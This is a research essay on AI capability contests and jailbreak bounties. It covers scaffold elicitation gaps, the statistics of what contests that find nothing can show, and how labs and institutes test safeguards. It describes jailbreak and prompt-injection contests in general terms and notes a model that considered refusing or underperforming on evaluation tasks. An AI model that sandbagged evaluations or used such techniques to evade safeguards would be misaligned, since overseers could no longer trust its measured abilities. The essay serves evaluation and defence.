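In the same contest, Imperturbable's developer reported 17 hours of work and CAI's team about 500, and both agents solved 19 of 20. That score is so close to the ceiling that the contest couldn't have shown much difference between them, so the tie doesn't show that long preparation is pointless. With a $7,500 prize, six entrants and time worth $50 an hour, the simplest contest model predicts about 21 hours each, close to Imperturbable's 17. At that rate, CAI's 500 hours would be worth $25,000, over three times the whole pool, so its team must have had other reasons to build the agent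 it entered.

Turnout was also unreliable. Petrov and Volkov invited two leading labs, three researchers and nine startups that sell automated hacking. One lab and one researcher accepted, but none of the startups did. The other three outside teams, including CAI, had volunteered. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the startups either have customers who don't need public proof or earn their reputations in ordinary bug bounties. If CAI had not entered the second contest, the highest score would have been 5, with no sign in the results that 20 was possible.

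Nobody knows how far above 20 the true maximum was. DARPA's organisers could count the flaws planted in their contest, but nobody had an independent measure of what the AI models in Palisade's contests could do, so those contests' recall is unknown. React&Plan was built around OpenAI's 2024 models, while Claude Code uses Anthropic's, so the difference between 14 and 19 could come from the model, the scaffold or both. To measure an elicitation gap, an organiser has to keep the model the same and let entrants change only what surrounds it.

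### Paying by the hour

The UK's AI Security Institute had tried a different kind of bounty a few months earlier. In late 2024 it invited proposals for new tests of autonomous AI systems, and for scaffolds it could buy or license to avoid underestimating the models it tested. Applicants first submitted a design. If the institute approved a test design, the applicant got £2,000 for computing. The institute expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for a successful test, or about £3,000 to £15,000 in total.

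This is closer to commissioning work than to running a contest. An entrant in Palisade's contest could work for weeks and get nothing, whereas a builder approved by the institute risked much less. The institute's terms might have suited the startups that ignored Palisade's invitation. The institute extended its deadline because interest was higher than it had expected, but it announced this before the work was done, so the announcement isn't evidence of whether any scaffold it bought raised a model's score. Paying by the hour also gets expensive. At the institute's rates for tests, 500 hours would cost £50,000 to £100,000. A builder who has met the criteria also has no more reason to continue than an entrant who has passed a fixed mark.

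### What ARC Prize measures

ARC Prize is the largest performance contest of this kind, and its results depend on which models and how much computing the rules allow. It uses puzzles devised by François Chollet, an AI researcher, that are easy for people but have been hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2 the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games with no instructions, and the score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with a person. Entries to the Kaggle contests run offline within strict limits on computing, and winners must publish their code.

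*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries in 2025, and the best scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The winners, from NVIDIA, had fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). The two 2026 contests together drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. The number of teams grew almost sixfold, and entries per team rose slightly, from about 10 to 12. If having more rivals discouraged effort, one would expect entries per team to fall, but larger prizes and cheaper AI help with programming may have made up for the longer odds.

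The rise from 24% to 91% isn't an elicitation gap, because some of it must be new skill. Entrants could choose a newer model and train it on puzzles they made themselves. One model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on the public leaderboard. It had no earlier training that could have given it a hidden ability to solve puzzles.

The unclaimed ARC prize is also easy to misread, because it shows only that no entrant scored 100% with a system that fitted the rules. The contest offered $700,000 for a score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody won it in 2026, and the best entry reached 72.56%. By then OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, but it couldn't compete because entries must be open and run offline. The winners of the halfway prize in June had all used open models of about 30 billion parameters, and two of their systems showed that adding to a scaffold does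 not always improve elicitation. The first-place team reported that better models had helped and that hand-built tools had made its system worse, according to ARC Prize (2026). The third-place team's system scored highest with all its extra components switched off.

ARC Prize also tests commercial models itself, outside the contest. These tests come much closer to measuring an elicitation gap because the model stays the same. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. In long games, the software also dropped the earliest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose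 from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much, according to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). ARC Prize has since tested models both ways.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's test, public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

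ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the better setup for GPT-6 Astra was also cheaper, costing about $19,000 rather than $26,000. The choice of setup can also change which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, compared with 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives the harness, or scaffold, too much credit for Astra's 99.9%. The setup contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep its own thoughts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored no higher than 38.3% with similar settings. But a scaffold can also include ideas about how to solve the task. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and plan its moves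 inside it. With unchanged weights, the model scored 95.35% on the public games. By that measure, OpenAI, which built the model, had found only 25 of the 82 points now known to have been available, or about 30%.

The 95.35% probably overstates the model's ability a little, because Zeng and colleagues could study the public games while they built the scaffold, and they used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80, keeping the better result. Prize organizers also have to decide what to allow. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, would permit general settings that any customer can use and rule out scaffolds made for the benchmark. That is sensible for comparing models. An evaluator worried about misuse would also want custom scaffolds, because an attacker would build one, but would have to accept that the score then partly reflects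 the builders' ingenuity.

### Hidden by post-training, or missed by a poor scaffold?

None of these gaps is good evidence that post-training had hidden anything. GPT-4o failed InterCode puzzles because it couldn't see its own earlier commands, and any model would have had the same trouble. The ARC-AGI-3 case is less clear, because post-training teaches current models to reason at length before they act, and they may come to depend on having that reasoning available later. If so, the standard setup exposed a dependence that post-training had created, but nobody seems to have tested this.

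Running the winning scaffold on the base model can show whether a gain comes from the scaffold itself or from recovering capabilities that post-training hid. Suppose a chat model scores 30 with a plain prompt and 60 with the scaffold. If the base model scores 75 with the same scaffold, post-training has probably suppressed at least 15 points that the scaffold can't recover in the chat model. A base score of 60 would suggest that the scaffold explains the whole gain. A very low base score would mean little, because a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may be unable to use the scaffold.

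Chess is the best-known case in which chat training seems to have masked a skill. In 2023 people were sharing videos of ChatGPT making illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that with the right prompt it could play at a rating of around 1000, a beginner's level. According to a later correction to the post, this estimate was too low. A related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, consistently played legal moves at 1800 to 2000, the level of a strong club player. OpenAI had built it to continue text, so it would follow the record of a game with the next move, while ChatGPT treated the same record as part of a conversation.

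A blogger known as Dynomight later ran 13 models against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than any other. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes Dynomight's theory that presenting the game as a chat makes the models play worse. Extensive work on the prompt brought GPT-4o almost level with the older model. So hobbyists who could only send prompts closed most of this gap without a prize. But they knew from a related model that good play was possible, and they could score every attempt with a chess program. People searching for a hidden ability usually lack both advantages.

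The comparison isn't a clean test of post-training, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had also gone through some, as its name suggests. The cause would be chat training in particular. *rauno's shortform* notes that GPT-4 lost many games by proposing illegal moves, which is partly a failure to keep to the format. The gap between base and chat versions was also much smaller in other companies' models, so something particular to OpenAI's training may explain much of the gap in its models.

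More recent cases are subtler. *BehaviorBox* (2025) compared how well base and post-trained models predict ordinary text. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was clearly worse overall, but of 26 kinds of text on which the two versions differed, it predicted 17 better, including much narrative writing. The base model was better at predicting things like archive formatting and source credits, which few chatbot users would need.

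*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training weakens a more useful skill, predicting how people behave. Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average difference was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, but it grew from one generation to the next in the Qwen family of open models. It also persisted when the researchers changed the prompt format, so this skill may be harder to recover by prompting than chess was.

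For reasoning, most of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning brings out latent capabilities rather than hiding them. According to *Physics of Language Models* (2026), it mainly sharpens lines of reasoning that the base model already has, although long training can add new ones. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested seven pairs of base and post-trained models for abilities that post-training might have hidden. The models had to apply a written definition to 300 yes-or-no cases. Where the post-trained models had stopped improving, their base versions did no better. The only sign of hidden ability was at 32 billion parameters, where the post-trained model did worse than its base version when both got the same prompt format.

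Performance prizes have concentrated on hacking and puzzles, where weak scaffolds were greatly reducing models' scores and post-training was probably helping. Most of the documented skills that post-training masks involve predicting chess moves, raw text or human choices, and no large prize has targeted those. A contest to get a post-trained Qwen model to predict human behaviour would be a more direct test. The base model's score would give entrants an independent target, which Palisade's contests lacked, and the organiser would not have to plant a hidden skill. If prompts alone fell short, the organiser could allow fine-tuning, the method that worked best in *The Elicitation Game*, though with enough training data entrants would be teaching the model the skill again.

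## How much a contest that finds nothing can tell us

Suppose an organiser offers a prize for getting a post-trained Qwen model to predict human behaviour better than it does by default, and nobody wins. The result is some evidence that the model has no such hidden skill. The strength of that evidence depends on the contest's recall, meaning how likely the contest was to find the skill if the model had it.

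### Updating after silence

Imagine 200 models, 100 of which have a particular hidden ability, and the same contest run on each. With a recall of 77%, the contests find the ability in 77 models and nothing in the other 123. Of those 123, 100 lack the ability and 23 still have it. A model whose contest found nothing therefore has a 23/123 chance of having the ability, or about 19%, down from 50%. If *p* is the probability before the contest and *r* is the recall, the probability afterwards is

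*p*(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*).

| Recall | Starting from 0.1 | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 77% | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

The starting belief matters a lot. In the chess case, people knew that a closely related model played well, so they might have started with a 0.9 probability that the model had a hidden capability. After a contest with 90% recall found nothing, they would still have put the odds at nearly even.

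A second contest that finds nothing adds evidence only if it could have found what the first one missed. If each contest has a one-in-three chance of finding a hidden capability that exists, and their misses are independent, two failed contests lower the probability that there is one from 0.5 to 0.31. If the same people return with the same ideas and the same access, the probability may stay at 0.40, its value after the first contest.

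The recall figure has to come from planted targets that resemble the ability the contest is looking for. The 77% figure comes from software flaws in code that the teams could read, and the one-in-three figure comes from backdoors in models whose weights entrants could download. Neither figure applies to people searching for a suppressed skill when they can only send prompts.

Software testers have studied this problem for longer. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends making many small changes to the program under test and counting how many the tests catch. It argues that this gives the best estimate of how many defects remain, and cites evidence that these artificial bugs resemble real ones. A ready-made set of bugs may not include the kind a tester is looking for.

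Recall measured on a few targets is also very uncertain. Jane Street's puzzle had only three large models, so the 95% confidence interval for recall ran from about 1% to 91%. If a similar contest found nothing, a starting probability of 0.5 that something was hidden could fall to 0.09 or stay at about 0.50. For DARPA's 70 planted flaws, the interval was 66% to 86%, which would put that probability between 0.12 and 0.25.

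### The rule of three

Organizers of a contest without planted targets can still report how many attempts failed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *q* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if all *n* attempts fail, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the "rule of three".

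For 300,000 failed messages, roughly the number in Anthropic's public test of 2025, the limit would be 1 in 100,000, which allows from zero to 10 successes in a million similar uses. But if the messages were small variations on 300 distinct ideas, *n* is closer to 300 and the limit is 1 in 100. That allows from zero to 10,000 successes in a million uses that each draw on an idea of the same kind.

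Anthropic's test is a good check on the rule because its winners came only in the last two of its seven days. If the messages were spread evenly, about 214,000 had failed by the end of the fifth day, and the rule would have given an upper limit of 1 success in 71,000 messages. Four entrants then passed all eight questions during the last 86,000 messages. That is about 1 in 21,000, more than three times the limit. The attempts weren't independent, because entrants were building on their earlier messages.

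Counting people instead of messages works better here. If all 339 participants had joined by the fifth day, the rule would have put the share who could succeed below 0.9%, but 1.2% eventually succeeded.

Whether a contest finds anything also depends on what the organiser counts as success. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, two of the four winners used several separate jailbreaks. Only one team found a clearly universal jailbreak. If that team had not entered and the contest had counted only clearly universal jailbreaks, it would have reported no success in 300,000 messages, even though the other three winners had answers to all eight questions.

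A contest that finds nothing can also tell us more if entrants had advantages that real attackers lack, because people who fail with those advantages would probably fail without them. *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that an automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged throughout the contest, although in ordinary use it could have repaired them.

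The rule gives an upper limit, which can be far above the actual rate. In one experiment in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a fine-tuned model failed 8 times in 100,000 runs. A tester who made only 512 runs would have had a 96% chance of seeing no failures. The rule would then have given a limit of 0.6%, about 73 times the measured rate.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits as estimates can distort later decisions. After 300 failures, the rule's limit is 1%. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would expect a rate of 0.33%, and another common "neutral" starting assumption gives 0.17%. The paper recommends using what is already known about the problem and considering the full range of plausible rates.

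Adding limits together makes the distortion worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out. Suppose a model withstands 300 independent attempts at each of ten forbidden tasks. Applying the rule to the ten tasks jointly gives a limit of about 1% on the chance that someone who tries each task once will succeed at any of them. Adding the ten separate limits gives 10%, even though all ten rates are very unlikely to be at their limits together.

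### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists who sample insects in a forest also need to know how much they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, adapts their methods to automated software testing, and organisers could apply them to contest logs in the same way. Let *n* be the number of successful attempts, *f*₁ the number of methods that appear exactly once among them, and *f*₂ the number that appear exactly twice. The Good-Turing estimator puts the probability that the next success uses a new method at

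*f*₁/*n*,

and the Chao estimator puts the number of methods that nobody has found at

*f*₁²/(2*f*₂).

If many methods turned up only once, others were probably missed by chance. Suppose 1,000 successes used 30 methods, of which eight appeared once and four appeared twice. The next success then has a 0.8% chance of using a new method, and about eight methods remain unfound, so entrants have found 30 of about 38, or 79%.

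Those 30 methods would account for about 99% of further successes, because the missing ones are rare. *Getting It All from the Crowd* (2012), which discusses these estimators for data collected from crowds, calls this share "coverage". An organiser who quoted the 99% as recall would overstate how much the contest had found.

In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, four of the five reusable families of attack came from one person each, and the fifth came from nine people. *STADS* (2018), a longer account of Böhme's approach, gives a version of Chao's formula for cases where nothing appears exactly twice: *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, here 4 × 3/2 = 6. By this estimate, the contest missed at least six families that similar entrants could have found, so its recall of such families was at most 5 in 11, or about 45%. This figure is very rough because it depends on four families with one finder each, in a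 selected set of attacks.

In general, Chao's estimate is a lower bound. *STADS* reports that it is accurate on average when the unseen items are about as hard to find as those seen once. Attacks that nobody has found are probably harder to find than those found once, so the true number of unfound attacks is likely larger than the estimate.

Copying makes the estimate too low. In the example with 30 methods, suppose four of the eight methods found once leak into the contest's chat and five more people use each of them. Nobody has discovered anything new, but *f*₁ falls from 8 to 4, and the estimated number of unfound methods falls from 8 to 2. The estimate is too high if judges count every rewording as a new method. To use these formulas, an organiser has to trace each method to the people who found it independently and publish the rule for telling methods apart.

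Shared limits on access are a more serious problem, because counting can't correct for them. Böhme's example is a phone app that fails only when the battery is low, tested by a program that can't simulate a low battery. The program could run until every behaviour it can reach had appeared many times, and the estimate of what was left to find would be close to zero. A contest that allows only prompts would give the same false reassurance about an ability that appears only after fine-tuning.

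A contest that finds nothing has no successful methods to count. Böhme instead counts all the behaviours that testing reveals, including harmless ones. If 600 kinds of response appeared exactly once in 300,000 messages, the next message has about a 0.2% chance of producing a new kind. The first success would also be new, so its chance should be no higher than 0.2%. This limit is 200 times looser than the one from the rule of three, but the count also shows whether entrants were still seeing new behaviour or repeating themselves. The method also assumes that attempts are independent. Contestants use earlier results to guide their search, which Böhme cautions breaks this assumption.

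Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, rejects attempts to count undiscovered vulnerabilities. Spring argues that modern software always contains more of them, citing proofs that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do. The objection may well apply to jailbreaks, since people can reword them endlessly. It matters less for the Good-Turing estimate, which concerns only the next attempt, or for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can reach a particular score.

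### Forecasting from near misses

Recording each failed attempt as a zero loses information, because a prompt that fails once might still work once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's chance of working and used the highest values to forecast how often the best prompt in a much larger set would work.

They found that the logarithm of the best prompt's success rate often shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 100. The base-10 logarithm has halved, from −4 to −2. If it keeps halving, the best of 10,000 prompts would work once in 10 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 3. A contest that tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have found nothing.

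Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their larger sets of prompts came from the same source as their smaller ones, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000.

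Measuring such small probabilities by ordinary repeated sampling takes a very large number of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number by altering the activations of a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. To recover the original model's rate, they weight each answer by how likely the original was to write it, relative to the altered copy. About 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers.

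Their results show how much a single try can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 forbidden requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request, without trying to jailbreak the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from 1 in 5,000 to almost 1 in 2. The method requires the model's weights, so only the developer of a closed model could apply it to a contest's failed entries.

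Another approach forecasts how many requests will give way under repeated attack. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chance of success per try varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests broken within *n* tries each, then for a larger number *N*,

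*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α,

where α is a number fitted to the data. If 100 tries break 40% of requests and α is 0.3, then 1,000 tries should break about 70%. The average error for such forecasts was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values hold only for the requests and attack method that produced them. The formula is also no help when every attempt on every request has failed, because α then has nothing to fit.

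All these forecasts fail if the sample lacks the kind of input that causes the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of one dangerous prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include one, but ten billion uses would include about a hundred. They also tried Jones and colleagues' method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. If a model's behaviour on common inputs is little guide to its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare failures from the common inputs, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to fail more predictably.

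A contest might miss a kind of input because none of the entrants thought of it. Forecasts are more dependable for ordinary use, where a developer can sample real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), simulated rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But a low rate in ordinary use is poor evidence that a determined person could not produce the behaviour at will. Nor does finding an input that causes a failure show how often the failure happens, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out.

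### Three reasons for silence

A contest can find nothing because people tried hard and failed, because few people tried, or because somebody succeeded and didn't report it. Recall in practice is therefore a product,

*r* = *a* × *b* × *c*,

where *a* is the chance that enough people search, *b* the chance that they find an existing ability if they do, and *c* the chance that a finder reports it. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.75 and *c* is 0.8. Recall is then only 30%, and silence lowers a starting probability of 0.5 to 0.41. If the organiser can show that people did search, *a* becomes 1 and the probability falls to 0.29. If a check of the logs also rules out an unreported success, it falls to 0.20. Nothing about the model or the contest has changed between 0.41 and 0.20, only what the organiser has shown about it.

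Evidence that people tried hard is most convincing when the same effort succeeded elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attacks on four models under identical conditions, measured by the cost of a reliable jailbreak. The testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two successes show that the testers were competent, so their failure on the other two models is better evidence than it would be alone, though stronger safeguards may call for different methods.

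Low effort is easy to overlook when the organiser doesn't publish the number of entrants or the hours they spent, as with OpenAI's biology bounties. Entrants who doubted there was anything to find may have quit early or never started.

The third possibility, that someone found something and didn't report it, gets the least attention. A finder may want to sell a jailbreak, save it for a contest with a larger prize or avoid legal trouble. Someone who falls just short of a fixed threshold may also submit nothing. An organiser that hosts the model can look for such cases by grading every attempt in its logs. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, entrants asked for a verdict on only about a quarter of their attempts, so the rest could have included an unreported success. Organisers can't check this way when entrants run the model themselves, as in OpenAI's Kaggle contest.

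Telling these cases apart requires data that most organisers have only partly published.

| What to publish | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Active entrants, hours and attempts, with the share from the busiest people | Whether many people searched or only a few |
| Attempts by date and by target | Whether people gave up early or avoided hard targets |
| Distinct ideas, how many appeared once or twice, and the rule for separating them | Whether further effort covered new ground |
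| Access, tools and the exact test for success | Which abilities the search could have found |
| Best partial results, including those below the prize mark | Whether a strict rule hid a real gain |
| Results on comparable planted targets under the same rules | How often a serious search fails |
| Grades for all logged attempts, and the grader's error rate | Whether somebody succeeded without a recorded win |
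| Terms on payment, secrecy and legal protection | Whether a finder had reason to keep quiet |

An organiser can release all of this as counts and scores, without publishing any prompt that would help someone misuse the model.

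## How evaluators use contests, and which designs would make them more reliable

Anthropic published much of this data in June 2026, when it released two versions of one model, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. They have the same weights, but Fable, the public version, has extra filters that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on their testing, describes a bug bounty on the cybersecurity filters, including the number of attempts, an estimate of the hours, the results and several reasons for caution. Anthropic used the bounty to judge the filters and measured the model's ability in other ways. Other developers and the government institutes mostly do the same.

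### Contests for safeguards, other tests for ability

Gray Swan ran Anthropic's bounty in two parts. The public part used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with nearly the same filters as Fable 5. By 5 June, entrants had made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal jailbreak, and only two that worked on a single task. In the private part, people whose identities Anthropic had verified made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, and none succeeded.

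Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that a failed attempt would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill. This is a good way to test a filter, but it won't reveal what a new model can do that older ones couldn't.

Anthropic switched off the safeguards to measure ability. Given a set of known crashes in Firefox, Mythos 5 built a working attack in 221 of 250 trials, or 88%, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. On another hacking test, Anthropic tried a small elicitation experiment in which software prompted the model to continue whenever it stopped early. The average score rose only from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16.

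For the biology tests most likely to provoke refusals, Anthropic used a helpful-only version. It also watched skilled people work with the model. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 72.5 working days on average, and two of the three teams without a specialist in the field beat all three teams that had one. The card mentions biology bounties only as a protection against misuse, alongside filters and access controls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, keeps this division between capability tests and protections, and says that outside evaluators may receive a model with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

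OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires separate reports on capabilities and safeguards. The company's biology bounties test safeguards, while it based its judgement about gpt-oss on versions it had trained to be as dangerous as possible. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company's largest bounty now pays up to that amount for an exceptional security finding, more than three times the reward for a universal biology jailbreak. OpenAI also brings in outside researchers to attack its systems using its own models, but this tests the company's defences rather than the models' full capabilities.

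Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) relies on "early warning evaluations", which use suitable scaffolds and are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Google DeepMind also helps fund Gray Swan's contest on hijacking agents, which measures security. CAISI uses the contest for that purpose too. It receives the data, including entrants' attack strategies, and plans to use them to improve its own security tests and advise on the design of later contests.

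The UK AI Security Institute tested ability and safeguards separately for Anthropic. To measure ability, it ran Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. The model took over one network in six of ten attempts but never finished a better-defended one, and the institute thought the results would probably have improved if the model had been allowed to process more text. To test Fable 5's safeguards, the institute used its own red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The main exception to the general pattern is the institute's 2024 bounty for scaffolds, and even then the institute planned to run the tests itself.

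A performance contest might have been most useful to Reflection AI, which released the weights of its first model in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan's contests under outside assurance and measures hacking ability with 50 private capture-the-flag challenges. Reflection acknowledges in the report that the scaffold was not tuned for security work and that a stronger one could raise the score materially. It still rated the risk "Limited", mainly because the model's success fell steeply on the harder challenges. A prize for the best scaffold would have tested that reasoning, and Reflection was releasing the weights anyway, but it co-sponsored the contest on hijacking agents instead.

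The usual ways of measuring ability also have elicitation gaps. Anthropic noticed that its helpful-only model considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks, though the company doubted that this changed its conclusions. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a later Anthropic card in which expert teams reported significant trouble with the product and its tools that was not necessarily the model's fault. Mowshowitz mostly agrees with Anthropic's decisions but considers them judgement calls, and wants the company to say what result would have crossed its threshold. Contests could therefore serve as a check on expert exercises, though no major developer or institute appears to use them that way.

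### Two criticisms of open contests, and the replies

Supporters of open contests point to the variety of people they attract. A developer probably would not have recruited the Melbourne lawyer who once led Gray Swan's Arena. Contests also keep up with new attacks, which is CAISI's main reason for taking part. Gray Swan had held six rounds of its indirect-injection contest by August 2026. It also trains an automated attacker on techniques from the Arena, so those techniques can be used to test models that were not in the contests. Reflection used this attacker on Beam. The techniques transfer imperfectly, since the part of the attacker that hijacks agents was trained against Claude models and may work less well on others.

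Contests can also provide cheap labor. Entrants in one of the Arena's contests worked for about $12 an hour, by the rough estimate given earlier. But evaluators must also pay to build the simulated environments, run the models and judge the entries, which may well cost more than the prizes.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case against relying on prompts. It argues that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can miss failures and can't easily find out why a model behaves as it does. Access to the weights lets them run stronger attacks, inspect the model's internals and fine-tune it. The paper also calls for auditors to see documentation and details of how the developer trained the model. The laboratory results support this case, since some locked models hardly improved under any prompt but improved when researchers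 retrained them.

One reply is that a success is evidence of a capability no matter what access contestants had, so the criticism applies only to contests that find nothing and to claims about the upper limit of what a model can do.

A second reply is that criminals attacking a closed model also have only prompts. This is reasonable for ordinary misuse, but not if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined state could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by theft. The reply also holds only if contestants have at least as much access as criminals. In Anthropic's bounty they had less, because they couldn't automate their attacks through the API that Anthropic sells to customers, or rewind a conversation after a filter had blocked it. Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind, and it got Fable 5 to complete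 about 5% of a set of short tasks, though Anthropic thinks those tasks were too simple for this to indicate a serious weakness.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that exercises called "red-teaming" differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and what decisions followed. They warn that treating such exercises as a cure for every risk comes close to security theatre.

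Organisers of recent contests publish the general nature of the tasks and the test for success, and Anthropic also said it expected its filters to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. It is still hard to tell whether the filters met that standard, because it depends on which results count as breaking them. The UK institute's red-teamers got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, but not a complete long task. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt an earlier attack, and then got Opus 4.8, which had filters much like Fable's, to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

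Events soon after the release made the choice of measure look more important. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the two models had returned by 1 July, after a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. A new filter blocked that technique more than 99% of the time. The bounty's headline result was that no one had found a universal jailbreak, which gave little warning of the problem. Either the technique was universal and the contest missed it, or it wasn't and the contest's main measure excluded a kind of jailbreak serious enough for a government to act on.

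### Public contests and private ones

Every model on Gray Swan's public Arena has its safeguards in place. Kahn reports that the company also runs private arenas for AI developers, where vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements sometimes work with unguarded models. Unguarded models matter for finding hidden abilities because entrants have no refusals or filters to get past, so an organiser can pay them for the quality of the model's work. For closed models and dangerous subjects, a private contest may be the only practical way to do that.

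Vetting excludes people who want to stay anonymous, who can't easily prove who they are or who want to publish what they find. It probably also excludes talented people whom nobody thought to invite. Anthropic says that its verification rules and the short running time limited the number of attempts in its private contest. Gray Swan addresses this by recruiting through the public Arena, where strong performers can win invitations to paid testing. Developers could also recruit from the organisations they already vet. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply to use the less restricted model. Staff at these organisations would bring knowledge of security and biology that experienced jailbreakers may lack.

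Secrecy has drawbacks too. Entrants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to object if the company plays down the result. They also lose the public credit that motivates many of them, so the organiser may have to pay more. A sensible compromise would be to give the full logs to a body such as CAISI or the UK institute and publish only counts and scores.

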